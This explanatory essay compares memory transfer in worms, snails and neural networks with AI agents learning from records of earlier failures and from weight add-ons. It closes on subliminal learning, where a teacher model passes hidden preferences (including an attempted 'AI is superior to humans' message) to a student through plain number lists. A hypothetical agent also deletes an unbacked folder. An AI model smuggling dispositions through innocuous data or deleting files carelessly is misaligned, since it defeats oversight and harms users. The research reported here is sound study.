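The index runs from −1, if every worm chooses PA14, to 1, if every worm avoids it. The Murphy laboratory puts sodium azide, which paralyses worms, on both spots so that they stay at the first one they reach. The Hunter laboratory often left out the azide and chilled the plates at the end instead. Kaletsky and colleagues tried the test without azide and got an index of 0.4 for worms that had never met PA14, meaning 70 per cent appeared to avoid it. They think the worms had gone to PA14, learned within the hour that it was bad for them, and left. If so, this learning during the test would hide any advantage that the descendants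 of trained worms had inherited.

In November 2025 a third laboratory, at Illinois State University, published its own attempt, *Independent validation of transgenerational inheritance of learned pathogen avoidance in Caenorhabditis elegans* (Akinosho, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used azide and ran four separate rounds of experiments, with 43 tests of grandoffspring. They found that avoidance lasted into that generation, though it was weaker than in the trained worms. They didn't test later generations.

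| Laboratory | How it recorded the choice | Untrained worms | Grandoffspring of trained worms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy | Azide | Attracted to PA14 | Avoided PA14 |
| Hunter | Azide in four experiments, cold in five | Usually not attracted | Avoided PA14 in one of nine experiments |
| Illinois State | Azide, at a lower dose | Attracted to PA14 | Avoided PA14 |

The azide probably isn't the whole explanation. MacNeil (2025) points out in *Twists and turns in the story of learned avoidance*, a commentary on the dispute, that the Hunter laboratory didn't find the effect when it did use azide. The Murphy laboratory also suspects that the Hunter laboratory's bacteria made too little P11, because the amount depends on growth conditions. The Hunter laboratory replied that there must have been enough, since some of the offspring avoided PA14, but it didn't measure P11. Nobody knows whether a small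 amount could affect one generation and not the next. Two laboratories now report the effect, so it looks more likely to be real than it did in early 2025, but it is evidently easy to miss.

Even a reliable effect might not be due to learning. If PA14 killed the worms that liked it most, later generations would avoid it because they descended from worms that liked it less. But *Nongenetic inheritance and multigenerational plasticity in the nematode C. elegans* puts deaths during training at only about 5 per cent. If 30 worms in 100 avoided PA14 before training and all five deaths were among the other 70, the share avoiding it would rise only from 30 per cent to about 32 per cent. Trained worms also lay fewer eggs, which could have a larger effect if the worms that already disliked PA14 laid the most. The P11 experiments make that less likely, because those worms weren't ill.

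If the inheritance is real, it counts as memory transfer, because a physical process passes a lesson from one body to another. As with the snails, there is no sign of an event memory.

### Faster relearning

A memory can also survive without affecting behavior. Suppose an animal learns to react to a tone that comes before a shock, and researchers then play the tone without the shock until the animal stops reacting. It may now look like an animal that never had the training. But if researchers pair the tone with the shock again, it usually relearns the reaction in fewer trials than it needed the first time. Psychologists call this advantage *savings*. If learning took n₁ trials the first time and n₂ the second, the proportion saved is (n₁ − n₂) / n₁.

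*Aplysia* shows savings too. *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* describes an experiment in which researchers sensitised snails, then used a chemical treatment to return their reflexes to normal. A little training brought the sensitisation back in these snails but produced none in snails that hadn't been trained before.

In *A Context-Free Model of Savings in Motor Learning* (2025), Shahbazi, Codol and colleagues trained 40 *recurrent neural networks* to reach for targets with a simulated arm, and found savings. These networks feed their activity back into themselves, so each step depends on earlier ones.

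1. Each network learned to reach in a straight line.
2. The researchers added a force that pushed the arm sideways, and the network learned to compensate for it.
3. They removed the force and retrained the network until it reached normally again. On average, its path was then within 0.1 millimetres of where it had been before it ever met the force.
4. They brought the force back.

The second time, the force pushed the arm less far off course at the start, and the networks learned to compensate faster. Nothing in a network's input showed whether the force was on, so the network couldn't have recognised the situation and switched to an old solution. The researchers found a lasting shift in the network's activity just before each movement. Savings increased when they moved the activity further in that direction, and shrank or disappeared when they moved it the other way.

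To check whether the networks had simply become better at dealing with forces in general, the researchers trained some networks on a force in the opposite direction before introducing the new one. These networks showed no savings, and the new force initially pushed them further off course than networks that had not been trained on any force. So a retained memory can make an error worse, like the wrong guess that stays with a person who has amnesia. Testing only for improvement would miss this kind of memory.

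Savings also depended on network size. About 80 per cent of networks with 256 units showed savings, but for networks with fewer than 32 units the proportion could fall almost to chance. So a network may have learned something earlier even if it shows no savings.

The knitting course that Shriya has to retake would be a good test for savings. If her predecessor needed ten lessons to learn to knit a sock and the restored Shriya also needs ten, there is no sign that any of the skill came back. If she needs six, she has saved 40 per cent, and it would be worth finding out why, since she might have a better teacher this time.

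### A fair test for a restored self

Suppose that a company claims it can recover the lesson of the August jump from what is left of the predecessor's brain and add it to the March backup. The company restores Shriya this way, and she jumps safely three times. To find out whether the procedure works, researchers would need some other Shriyas to compare her with. They could start four kinds of copy from the March backup and have them all jump in a simulator:

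1. A copy with nothing added. Her errors show how often Shriya makes the mistake anyway.
2. A copy with an irrelevant lesson, perhaps from a frightening kayak accident, which the company adds by the same procedure. She shows whether any added fright makes Shriya more careful, much as Jacobson's pseudoconditioned worms showed whether shocks alone were enough.
3. A copy with the parachute lesson.
4. A copy with nothing added who hears about the accident from Alaleh.

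Nobody should tell the first three copies how the predecessor died; only the fourth should be told. If the third makes fewer errors than the first two, the procedure has given her something useful and specific. If she makes no fewer errors than the fourth, the procedure prevents no more errors than telling her would and costs the company more, although it may still have transferred a memory.

The researchers should also test the copies on the same mistake in a new form, for example in a jump over water, where Shriya would have no trees or houses to judge her height by. They should add a task in which caution is the mistake, such as a jump where opening too early would carry her into power lines. A copy who is merely nervous will do badly at this, but one who understands what went wrong in August should do better.

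The table gives invented numbers of late openings in 100 simulated jumps, to show how the results would differ.

| What is really going on | Nothing added | Irrelevant lesson | Parachute lesson | Parachute lesson, over water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The simulator is easier than the August jump | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Any added fright makes her careful | 20 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| She learned only how that one landing area looks | 20 | 20 | 2 | 20 |
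| She learned that she opens too late | 20 | 20 | 2 | 4 |

If the researchers had tested only the copy with the parachute lesson, and only over the original landing area, they couldn't have told three of these four cases apart.

Each jump needs a fresh copy. If one copy made all 100 jumps, she would learn from her own close calls, as the untrained roundworms apparently did when no azide stopped them. The wind, the light and the aircraft should also vary, or the 100 jumps might be little more than one jump repeated. Developers can already restart an AI agent this often. With conscious copies like Shriya, someone would also have to decide what happens to several hundred people after the experiment.

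The number of jumps needed depends on how common the mistake is. At a rate of 0.2, 100 jumps by copies with nothing added should produce about 20 late openings, which is enough for an improvement to show. If Shriya's real rate is 0.02, those copies have a 13 per cent chance of making no mistakes in 100 jumps, and then no lesson could look useful. At that rate, about 1,000 jumps would be needed to expect 20 late openings.

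The researchers should decide in advance what counts as opening the parachute late, and the scorer shouldn't know which copy is jumping. Copies who open late can practise until they get it right. If those with the parachute lesson need less practice than those with nothing added, they retained something from August that their first jump didn't show.

None of this would show whether Shriya remembers the August jump as an event. To show that, she would have to know something about it that nobody could have told her. Suppose her predecessor drew one of 1,000 different cards before the jump, looked at it and sealed it in an envelope. The restored Shriya has a 0.001 chance of naming the card if she is guessing. If we assume she has a 0.8 chance when she remembers that day, one correct answer has a likelihood ratio of 800, compared with 1.8 for three safe jumps.

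Few people prepare an envelope before an accident, but a camera on the predecessor's helmet might have survived. If the investigators keep the film private until they have questioned Shriya, they can compare her account with it.

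## AI agents given records of their earlier failures

An AI agent that starts a new task usually has the same weights as last time and nothing in its context from earlier attempts. It is in much the same position as the Shriya who wakes from the March backup. The agent has all the tendencies that led to its predecessor's mistakes, but no record of those mistakes unless someone puts one in its context.

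That account can be much fuller than anything Alaleh could tell Shriya, because software can save everything the predecessor did and observed. Researchers call this record a *trajectory*. Shriya needs to hear about August only once, but the agent needs the record again every time it starts, unless developers train the lesson into its weights.

Most systems that give agents such records work in a cycle:

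1. The agent attempts a task.
2. The system checks whether the attempt succeeded and stores a record. This can be the trajectory itself or a lesson that a model has drawn from it.
3. When the next task begins, the system looks for relevant records and adds them to the context.
4. The agent attempts the new task, which produces another record.

### A second try at the same task

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) described an early system of this kind. After a failed attempt, a language model read the record of the attempt and wrote a short explanation of what had gone wrong and what to do instead. The agent then restarted the task with up to three of these explanations in its context.

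One set of tests used ALFWorld, a simulated household in which the agent acts by typing commands. In one task, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It searched the drawers, then found a mug on desk 1 and took it. Desk 1 also had a lamp, but the agent went on to desk 2 and tried to switch on a lamp that wasn't there. Afterwards it wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that there was a lamp on desk 1. On its second attempt, it went straight to desk 1, picked up the mug and switched on the lamp.

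The agent's explanation of its failure was doubtful. The order in which it dealt with the mug and the lamp made no difference, since both were on the same desk, and the agent again took the mug first when it succeeded. Knowing where the lamp was helped it this time, but that knowledge would be useless in another house, so the agent had not learned how to find lamps in general.

With reflections, the agent eventually completed 130 of the 134 household tasks. An agent that retried without reflections stopped improving after six or seven attempts. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the agent without reflections never solved a question it had failed the first time, even though a temperature of 0.7 allowed its answers to vary. Agents with reflections solved some of these questions. Showing the agent its last trajectory helped, and adding a reflection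 raised its score by another 8 percentage points.

Reflections didn't always help. In a simulated online shop called WebShop, the agent showed no sign of improvement after four attempts, and its reflections contained nothing useful. A weaker model, StarChat-beta, solved 26 per cent of a set of programming problems with or without reflections.

The agent also needs to know whether it failed. Shinn and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 50 hard programming problems, and it solved 60 per cent on the first try. When it wrote tests for its own programs and reflected on the failures, it solved 68 per cent. It still solved 60 per cent with tests alone, but only 52 per cent with reflections alone. Without tests, it couldn't tell which programs already worked, and it broke some of them by trying to correct them.

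### Keeping the record or keeping the rule

Shriya's next jump will differ from the one in August, so she needs a lesson that applies to new cases. ExpeL, a system that Andrew Zhao and colleagues presented in 2024, aims to give AI agents such lessons by keeping a list of general rules. According to *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026), ExpeL reviews the whole list against each successful attempt and adds, edits or removes rules. A rule is shorter than a trajectory and may apply to many tasks. But to write one, a model has to infer which of the many actions in the trajectory mattered, and it may be wrong.

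In *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026), Wang, Panaganti and Zhou compared stored trajectories with stored rules. They ran three models on each of ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, which simulates school science experiments. In each of ten rounds, an agent attempted 50 practice tasks and updated its memory. The researchers then froze the memory and tested the agent on other tasks: 134 in ALFWorld, 100 in WebShop and 60 in ScienceWorld. They ran everything three times.

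The table gives the percentage of test tasks that each agent completed after the last round. "Stored rules" is a simpler rule memory that the researchers built for comparison. "Temporary rules" is the design they recommend, which keeps only trajectories and results. For each task it either shows the agent some old trajectories or writes guidance from them, and it discards the guidance afterwards.

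| Model and benchmark | No memory | ExpeL | Stored rules | Stored trajectories | Temporary rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 29.3 | 7.2 | 42.7 | 41.6 | 54.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 33.3 | 38.0 | 37.3 | 45.3 | 46.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout, ScienceWorld | 9.4 | 5.0 | 18.9 | 20.0 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 70.4 | 88.0 | 84.7 | 84.4 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 36.0 | 47.3 | 38.3 | 50.7 | 54.0 |
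| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 27.2 | 32.8 | 34.0 | 43.8 | 52.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B, ALFWorld | 72.7 | 96.7 | 92.7 | 96.0 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, WebShop | 43.3 | 38.6 | 45.3 | 48.0 | 53.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, ScienceWorld | 44.2 | 51.3 | 46.7 | 51.7 | 54.1 |

In the same simulated household, ExpeL cut Llama-4-Scout's success rate from 29.3 to 7.2 per cent but raised Gemma-4-31B's from 72.7 to 96.7 per cent. The researchers' own rule memory raised Llama-4-Scout's rate to 42.7 per cent, slightly more than stored trajectories did, and beat having no memory in all nine settings, so stored rules aren't harmful in general. Llama-4-Scout may have written bad rules for ExpeL or followed reasonable ones badly, but the study doesn't separate these explanations.

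Agents given stored trajectories also did better than agents with no memory in every setting, and better than agents given stored rules in seven of the nine. On average, agents completed 53.5 per cent of tasks with trajectories, 49.0 per cent with rules and about 41 per cent with neither. Agents given both averaged only 49.3 per cent. With both, the Llama-4-Scout agent apparently stopped almost at once on ScienceWorld tasks, making about one model call per task, compared with about five when it had only trajectories.

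The temporary rules did best overall, averaging 59.9 per cent, though some of that lead may come from well-chosen settings. When the researchers changed one setting from 0.998 to 0.99, which made the system discount old results slightly faster, Qwen3-Coder-Next's score in ALFWorld fell from 96.0 to 87.3 per cent.

### How a wrong rule could outlive its deletion

Wang and colleagues suggest that stored rules can do lasting damage through a cycle they call *error reproduction*. For example, an agent might wrongly conclude that people keep microwaves in cupboards.

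1. The rule enters the agent's context, and the agent searches every cupboard before it notices the microwave on the counter.
2. It heats the egg anyway, so the system stores the attempt as a success.
3. A model looks for patterns in the successful attempts, sees that they begin with a search of the cupboards, and writes the same rule again.

Deleting the original rule wouldn't end the cycle, because the trajectories it shaped would still be in memory.

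The researchers divide the process into three probabilities. Let q be the chance that a new rule is based on at least one attempt made with a bad rule in the context. Let α be the chance that the new rule is then also bad, and η the chance that the system stores that bad rule. The chance that one round of rule-writing adds a bad rule in this way is qαη. With invented values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, it is 18 per cent. This calculation doesn't prove that the old rule caused the new one, because the new rule might be just as likely to be bad if the agent had never seen a bad rule.

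To look for the cycle in practice, the researchers flagged a rule as bad if agents' success rate was at least 5 percentage points lower on tasks for which they had retrieved it. In most of the six settings examined, a rule was more likely to be flagged if it came from attempts made with a flagged rule in the context. The largest difference was 55 percentage points, for Llama-4-Scout in ALFWorld.

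This is weak evidence. A good rule would be flagged if the system retrieved it mainly for hard tasks. New rules from those attempts would probably come up for the same hard tasks and be flagged too, even if no error passed from one rule to the next. The researchers accept that the pattern doesn't establish a cause, and say they haven't checked the figures against the detailed logs.

The evidence that keeping the rules does harm is stronger. In another experiment, the system wrote guidance for each task as usual, then either discarded it or stored it for later tasks. Storing it cut Llama-4-Scout's success rate from 54.7 to 26.7 per cent in ALFWorld and from 46.3 to 34.0 per cent in WebShop. Qwen3-Coder-Next's success rate fell by 3.3 and 6.7 points respectively. But agents might do worse simply because they keep following the same bad rules, even if those rules never produce new ones.

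### Similar failures after new lessons

A lesson may cause the next mistake, as in the cycle that Wang and colleagues describe, or simply fail to prevent it. *DeepEdu-F* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a paper about an AI tutor for Vietnamese schools, reports on an agent that attempted 500 tasks from a financial-reasoning benchmark called Formula. After each task, a model could add lessons to a *playbook* that the agent read before the next one. The agent answered 142 tasks incorrectly. Of these failures, 115 resembled at least one later failure, and 17 resembled 20 or more.

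The researchers used a language model to turn each description of what went wrong and why into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They counted two failures as similar if their descriptions had a similarity score above 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. "The agent divided by the wrong year's revenue" and "The agent divided by the wrong year's profit" might get a high score. Both failures could come from the same careless habit, or one could come from a misread table and the other from a misunderstood formula. If the causes differ, a lesson about the first failure might not apply to the second.

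The study also doesn't report how often two failures would look similar by chance. If every pair of descriptions had a 4 per cent chance of scoring above 0.8, independently of the others, about 82 per cent of 142 failures would have at least one later match, close to the agent's 81 per cent. At that rate, though, chance would almost never produce a failure with twenty later matches, so some kinds of failure probably did recur. Some kinds of task may also have come up more often than others. There was no second run in which the agent got no lessons, so nobody can say how many more failures it would have had without them.

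Accumulating lessons can also make an agent perform worse. In a separate run on another financial benchmark, FiNER, the system could add lessons but never correct or remove them. Accuracy peaked at 56.95 per cent after 150 steps. After 1,000 steps the playbook had 919 entries and accuracy had fallen to 6.85 per cent. At least nine in ten of the final responses either contained no answer the software could find or didn't give the four labels each question asked for. The agent may still have known plenty about finance despite the low score.

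Nguyen and colleagues therefore let the system revise, merge and delete lessons. When the system diagnosed a new failure, they also showed it similar confirmed ones. Final accuracy rose from 70.0 to 80.5 per cent on Formula and from 53.6 to 59.7 per cent on FiNER.

### Lessons that the agent can check

An agent that has only a rule can't tell whether the rule was a sound conclusion from what happened. Lee and colleagues looked at tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts without memory but then failed with memory. They had another model compare each of 355 such failures with a successful attempt and decide what had gone wrong.

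| Apparent cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| The agent followed a wrong lesson | 70 |
| It followed a valid lesson in a case that the lesson didn't cover | 41 |
| It misused a valid lesson | 45 |
| It followed one lesson when memory held a better one | 28 |
| No link to memory | 171 |

About 52 per cent of the failures seemed to come from something in memory. The model classified the failures using the agent's written reasoning, which may not show what caused them.

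One wrong lesson in ExpeL was that a lamp task like the one in the Reflexion experiment was finished once the object was beside the lit lamp. The attempt that produced the lesson showed otherwise, but the agent had only the lesson, so it followed it and failed.

The researchers' system, WikiTrace, links each lesson to a summary of the attempt it came from and to the full trajectory. The agent starts with all the lessons and has instructions to open the linked records if a lesson lacks a necessary detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed attempt. In one crafting task based on Minecraft, one lesson ruled out a method that another recommended. The agent opened the records, saw that the method had worked, and used it. An agent with the same lessons but no records followed the wrong lesson.

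Across eight groups of tasks, the agent's average score was 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with the linked records as well. ExpeL scored 80.3. An average can hide new failures, so Lee and colleagues also measured *gain*, the share of previously failed tasks that the agent now solved, and *regression*, the share of previously solved tasks that it now failed. If an agent solves a proportion s of tasks without memory, and G and R are its gain and regression, memory changes its success rate by

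(1 − s)G − sR.

An agent that already solves 80 per cent of tasks therefore benefits only if its gain is more than four times its regression. A bad lesson can do more harm to a better agent because it has more successes to lose.

Regression was 6.5 per cent with the lessons alone and 4.5 per cent with the linked records. Running the agent again without memory gave 9.7 per cent, because it sometimes fails a task that it usually solves. Some failures that seem to be caused by memory are therefore due to chance.

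In the two sets of tasks where the researchers separated lessons from failed and successful attempts, agents did better with those from failures than with those from successes, and best with both. But when agents had only the lessons, those from failures alone caused the most regression, more than 9 per cent in both sets. An agent given a failed attempt has to guess which step was the mistake, whereas a successful attempt shows at least one way to do the task.

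### Errors that the model mistakes for examples

A reflection records that the agent's predecessor failed, but a model's context can also contain earlier errors that aren't marked as errors. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such unmarked errors in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, using a very simple task. They gave a model a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. If the first word is "apple" (7) and the second is "chair" (−20), the right answers are 7 and then −13.

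The researchers replaced a model's earlier answers with ones they had written, varied how many were wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so earlier errors didn't automatically make later answers wrong. Models still made more mistakes when their history contained more errors, an effect the researchers call *self-conditioning*.

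Developers train language models largely to predict how a text continues, and after a page of wrong sums, another wrong sum is a likely continuation. Amnesic patients similarly repeat wrong guesses that they can't recognise as wrong. Making the models larger didn't remove this effect. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model in the test were nearly perfect at turn 100 if all the earlier answers were right, but did worse as the number of earlier errors increased.

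The accuracy of the Qwen3 *thinking* models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, stayed steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. These models had further training that rewarded them for solving problems, which may have weakened their tendency to continue whatever came before. The software also removed their earlier reasoning from the context, and in the reasoning the researchers inspected, the models worked out each answer without referring to previous ones. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step or check their answers didn't fully prevent earlier mistakes from lowering their accuracy.

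Removing the earlier turns from the context reduced the effect in ordinary models. This amounts to restoring the agent from a snapshot taken before the errors, so here the restored agent does better because it lacks its predecessor's history. It would also lose anything useful in that history, such as the running total, unless someone passed that on separately.

The models in this experiment date from 2025, and the researchers warn that further training could change the result. They report the same problem in more realistic tasks, including ALFWorld and WebShop. Their main experiment doesn't show what would happen if the context clearly marked each wrong answer as wrong.

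### When a record helps

A record can prevent a mistake only if it is accurate, reaches the agent at the right moment and applies to the new case. If each condition independently holds 80 per cent of the time, all three hold about 51 per cent of the time.

Wang and colleagues directly tested how the accuracy of rules affected performance on 30 tasks involving everyday apps. GPT-5.5 wrote matching pairs of rules in advance, one correct and one wrong. Qwen3-Coder-Next completed 23 per cent of the tasks without any rules, 40 per cent with the correct ones and 20 per cent with the wrong ones. That is about five more tasks with the correct rules and about one fewer with the wrong ones, though a difference of one task could easily be chance in so small a test.

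The right time to consult the records depends on how serious a mistake would be. WikiTrace had its largest advantage over lessons alone, 17.3 points, when something had blocked the agent and it searched the records for a specific fact. In routine checks the advantage was only 3.4 points. The agent chose when to look, so the tasks may also have differed in other ways. Waiting until something goes wrong is reasonable in a simulated kitchen, where a failed command wastes one step, but Shriya has to read about the August jump before she gets on the plane.

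Agents have the most trouble judging whether a record applies when the new case is unfamiliar. In the Minecraft tasks, ExpeL's rules raised the agent's score from 72.3 to 74.0 per cent on items it had practised making, but lowered it from 56.3 to 51.0 per cent on new ones. The gain is well within the variation between runs, but the drop is somewhat larger. WikiTrace raised the same two scores to 93.3 and 81.3 per cent, so experience with one item can help with another. Retrieving more records doesn't always improve results. When Wang and colleagues varied how many trajectories their system retrieved, Qwen3-Coder-Next completed 86.0 per cent of the ALFWorld tasks with one, 96.0 per cent with five and 91.3 per cent with ten. The score may have fallen at ten because the extra trajectories came from less similar tasks.

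## Lessons written into an AI model's weights

An agent that relies on records has to receive them again every time it starts. Further training removes that need by changing the weights. Suppose someone asks an agent to free up disk space, and it deletes a folder that had no backup. A developer could write a practice example in which the agent gets a similar request and looks for backups before deleting anything. Training software measures how probable the model makes each token of the good response, given the request, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that response more probable. After enough examples, the model tends to look for backups first, even when its context contains nothing about the earlier loss.

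That tendency is a learned disposition. The practice examples needn't mention the lost folder, so the model may be unable to say why it checks, much as Claparède's patient couldn't say why she refused to shake his hand.

Training can also damage abilities unrelated to the lesson, because the same weights contribute to many tasks. In a toy model of how this happens, the output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and both weights start at 1.

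| Task | Inputs (x₁, x₂) | Right output | Output before training | Output after training on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| New | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The new task's second input is 0, so w₂ has no effect on the error and training changes only w₁. It rises to 3, which solves the new task but causes errors on the old one, even though weights of 3 and −1 would have solved both. Researchers call losing old abilities in this way *catastrophic forgetting*. Mixing in examples of old tasks helps, but a developer can't include examples of everything that a large model already does well.

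### A library of small corrections

Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, try to avoid this damage by leaving the original weights unchanged. A model stores its weights in large grids of numbers called matrices. For some of these matrices, the researchers train a small add-on made from two other matrices, a tall, narrow B and a short, wide A, so that the model uses W + BA in place of the original matrix W. If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million numbers, while a B with 16 columns and an A with 16 rows contain only 160,000 between them. The number 16 is the *rank* of the add-on. The researchers use this rank, fix A in advance and train only B, so the count of numbers adjusted for each lesson is at most about 0.02 per cent of the count in the whole model.

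Their system works like this:

1. The agent attempts a task with its original weights.
2. An external check reports whether it succeeded. If it failed, the system records only the general kind of failure, such as a wrong answer or too many steps.
3. The model reads the trajectory of the failed attempt and writes up to 24 practice examples, each with an instruction and a good response. Its own instructions forbid it to include the answer to the failed task.
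4. The system trains an add-on on these examples and stores it with a description of the task. Writing the examples and training the add-on takes about eight minutes on one specialised chip.
5. The agent tries again with the add-on loaded. If it still fails, the system removes the add-on and lets the original model have one last attempt, telling it only that its earlier answer was wrong.
6. When the agent fails a later task, the system looks for an add-on from a similar task and loads it for the retry.

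In one task, the agent had to list the filling ingredients in a recorded recipe for strawberry pie. It wrote "lemon juice" and "vanilla extract", but the right answer specified freshly squeezed lemon juice and pure vanilla extract. The model wrote practice examples on turning recordings into lists, including one on listing the dry ingredients in a baking recording. With an add-on trained on these examples, the agent gave the exact list. Nobody had told it which words were missing, so luck may have helped.

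The original model makes the first attempt at every task, even if the library already contains a suitable lesson. So in ordinary use, the agent may repeat the old mistake before the system loads the correction.

### How much the lessons helped

The recipe came from work on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 questions that require web searches, calculations and reading files. Qwen3.6-27B, a model with about 27 billion weights, answered 38.8 per cent correctly on its first attempt and 55.8 per cent by the end of the procedure, a gain of 28 questions. It answered 21 of these with an add-on and seven on the last attempt without one. Agents given the same reflections in their context instead scored 10.3 percentage points lower. The last attempt may account for part of this difference, if those agents didn't get one.

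An agent can also succeed on a retry without having learned anything. When the researchers gave the original model three attempts at each question and counted the question as correct if any attempt succeeded, its score rose by 10.9 points. With six attempts, it matched the full procedure, which averaged 2.1 attempts per question. The main measured advantage of the lessons on GAIA was therefore that the agent needed fewer attempts.

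To see whether the lessons lasted, Kansal and colleagues took 185 tasks that the agent had previously failed and presented each one three more times. The tasks came from the benchmarks GAIA, Terminal-Bench (working through typed computer commands) and Claw-Eval (email, calendars and business software). Each time, agents with and without lessons had up to two attempts. The table converts the reported percentages into numbers of tasks.

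| Benchmark | Earlier mistakes | Solved the first time, without lessons | Solved the first time, with lessons | Solved all three times, without lessons | Solved all three times, with lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 101 | 22 | 28 | 7 | 20 |
| Terminal-Bench | 44 | 12 | 13 | 6 | 7 |
| Claw-Eval | 40 | 8 | 11 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 185 | 42 | 52 | 18 | 35 |

The share of the 185 tasks that the agent solved all three times rose from 9.7 to 18.9 per cent, but the agent still failed at least once on 150 of them. Most of the improvement was on GAIA. On Terminal-Bench, the lessons increased the number of tasks solved all three times by only one.

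The original model solved 18 tasks all three times. If it had had the same 42 in 185 chance of solving every task each time, it would have solved only about two tasks all three times. It could evidently do some of these tasks quite reliably, so its original failures on them were lapses, as Shriya's misjudgment may have been.

The content of the lesson mattered. The full procedure recovered 27.7 per cent of the agent's GAIA failures. When the researchers instead loaded the add-on from the least similar task, the agent recovered only 9.6 per cent, fewer than when it simply tried again. This comparison is a control, like the irrelevant kayak lesson in the test for Shriya, and suggests that a wrong lesson can be worse than none. Combining all the lessons in a single add-on recovered 16.7 per cent at best, perhaps because the lessons interfered with one another.

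Some lessons also helped with different tasks. An add-on made after the agent failed a question about academic publications helped it count the revisions of a Wikipedia page. It had first answered 2,610, but with the add-on it gave the correct figure, 2,732. Both tasks required going through every page of a long list before counting. In another trial, lessons from easy GAIA questions raised success on 86 harder ones from 40.7 to 51.2 per cent. Giving the original model two attempts raised it to only 43 per cent.

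An add-on resembles what the imaginary company offered Shriya. The original weights are like her March backup, and the add-on supplies something learned later without changing them. Anyone restoring the agent would have to save the add-ons and their task descriptions too.

### Knowledge that works in one direction

A model can learn a fact in training and still be unable to use it for a slightly different purpose. Suppose a developer trains a model on a sentence with invented names, "Tobin is Mara's son". The model may learn to complete that sentence but fail when asked who Tobin's parent is. It can usually answer easily if the sentence is in its context, so it can reverse a relationship, but it can't always do so with one it learned in training.

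In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue that this is one case of a more general weakness. The term comes from early twentieth-century experiments with rats. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze and ignored the food and water in it. When researchers put them back later, hungry or thirsty, they hurried to the right place, because they had learned where the food and water were before they needed either.

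Training a model to perform a task on an episode teaches it the correct response for that task. According to Lampinen and colleagues, the model often can't later use the same episode for a different task when it has to rely on its weights alone, even if it knows how to do that task and would succeed with the episode in its context.

Suppose the record of the day the folder was deleted also shows that the nightly backup program had been failing for a month. A developer trains the agent to check for backups before deleting files. If someone later asks the agent which programs need repair, that training won't have taught it to mention the backup program. An agent that could read the whole record might notice the problem.

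Lampinen and colleagues therefore propose storing whole episodes and returning the relevant ones to the context when needed. They tested this with an *oracle*, a retrieval system designed to supply relevant episodes, and found that it helped on many of the tasks where training alone failed. A real agent would have to find the right episode itself. The models also learned to use retrieved episodes better if their training had included texts in which earlier information helped with a later part.

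Another solution is to work out the useful implications beforehand and train on those too. Kansal and colleagues do some of this when their model writes varied practice examples, but somebody has to guess which implications will matter. Someone cleaning up after the deleted folder, for example, might not think to write an example about repairs.

The two studies tested different things, so their findings about whether weights or context is better may not conflict. Kansal and colleagues mostly gave the agent the same task again or a similar one, which suits a trained disposition. Lampinen and colleagues studied new uses for old information. They accept that training is good at combining many experiences into general knowledge, and that models sometimes connect facts from separate training documents, although not usually very well. Similarly, in humans, damage to the hippocampus impairs some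 kinds of latent learning. E.P. and G.P., who had such damage, couldn't apply what they had learned about pairs of objects once the pairs were broken up.

### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

Training can also pass on a disposition that the training text doesn't appear to contain. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the experiment:

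1. Researchers give one model, the *teacher*, a system prompt that makes it love owls.
2. They ask the teacher to continue short lists of numbers, such as one that begins 192, 437, 362.
3. They throw away any answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. They train a *student*, which starts from the same model as the teacher, on the remaining lists. The student never receives the system prompt.
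5. They ask the student to name its favorite animal.

The student often names an owl, although its training lists contained no words.

Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25,800 lists of numbers and a teacher model that favored cats. Both teacher and student started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers asked the student about its favorite animal in 50 different ways, collecting 20 answers to each. The student named cats in 3 per cent of its answers after training that could change every weight, and in 87 per cent after training that changed only an add-on of rank 1, the smallest possible.

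The researchers had expected limits on training to reduce this hidden influence. They suggest that a student with few numbers to adjust can't memorise thousands of lists, so it makes a simpler change that fits them all and includes the teacher's preference. If so, adding more lists should have a similar effect, because it also makes memorising harder. With 500,000 lists, even the student that could change all its weights acquired a strong preference for cats. Repeating the same 10,000 lists up to 40 times had a much weaker effect on students with high-rank add-ons. These results fit the explanation, but Feng and colleagues still treat it as a hypothesis.

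Small add-ons help protect a model's other abilities, but if the effect extends to other traits, they may also make the model more open to hidden influence.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) also reports a strong transfer of a preference for cats through numbers, but it used the same Qwen model, so it adds little evidence about how common the effect is. Morgulis and Hewitt found less consistent transfer in *Subliminal Steering* (2026). When they gave teachers a preference through a system prompt, only one of the four models they tested passed it on to a meaningful degree. The method also failed with a more complicated message, "AI is superior to humans".

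### Why a shared starting point matters

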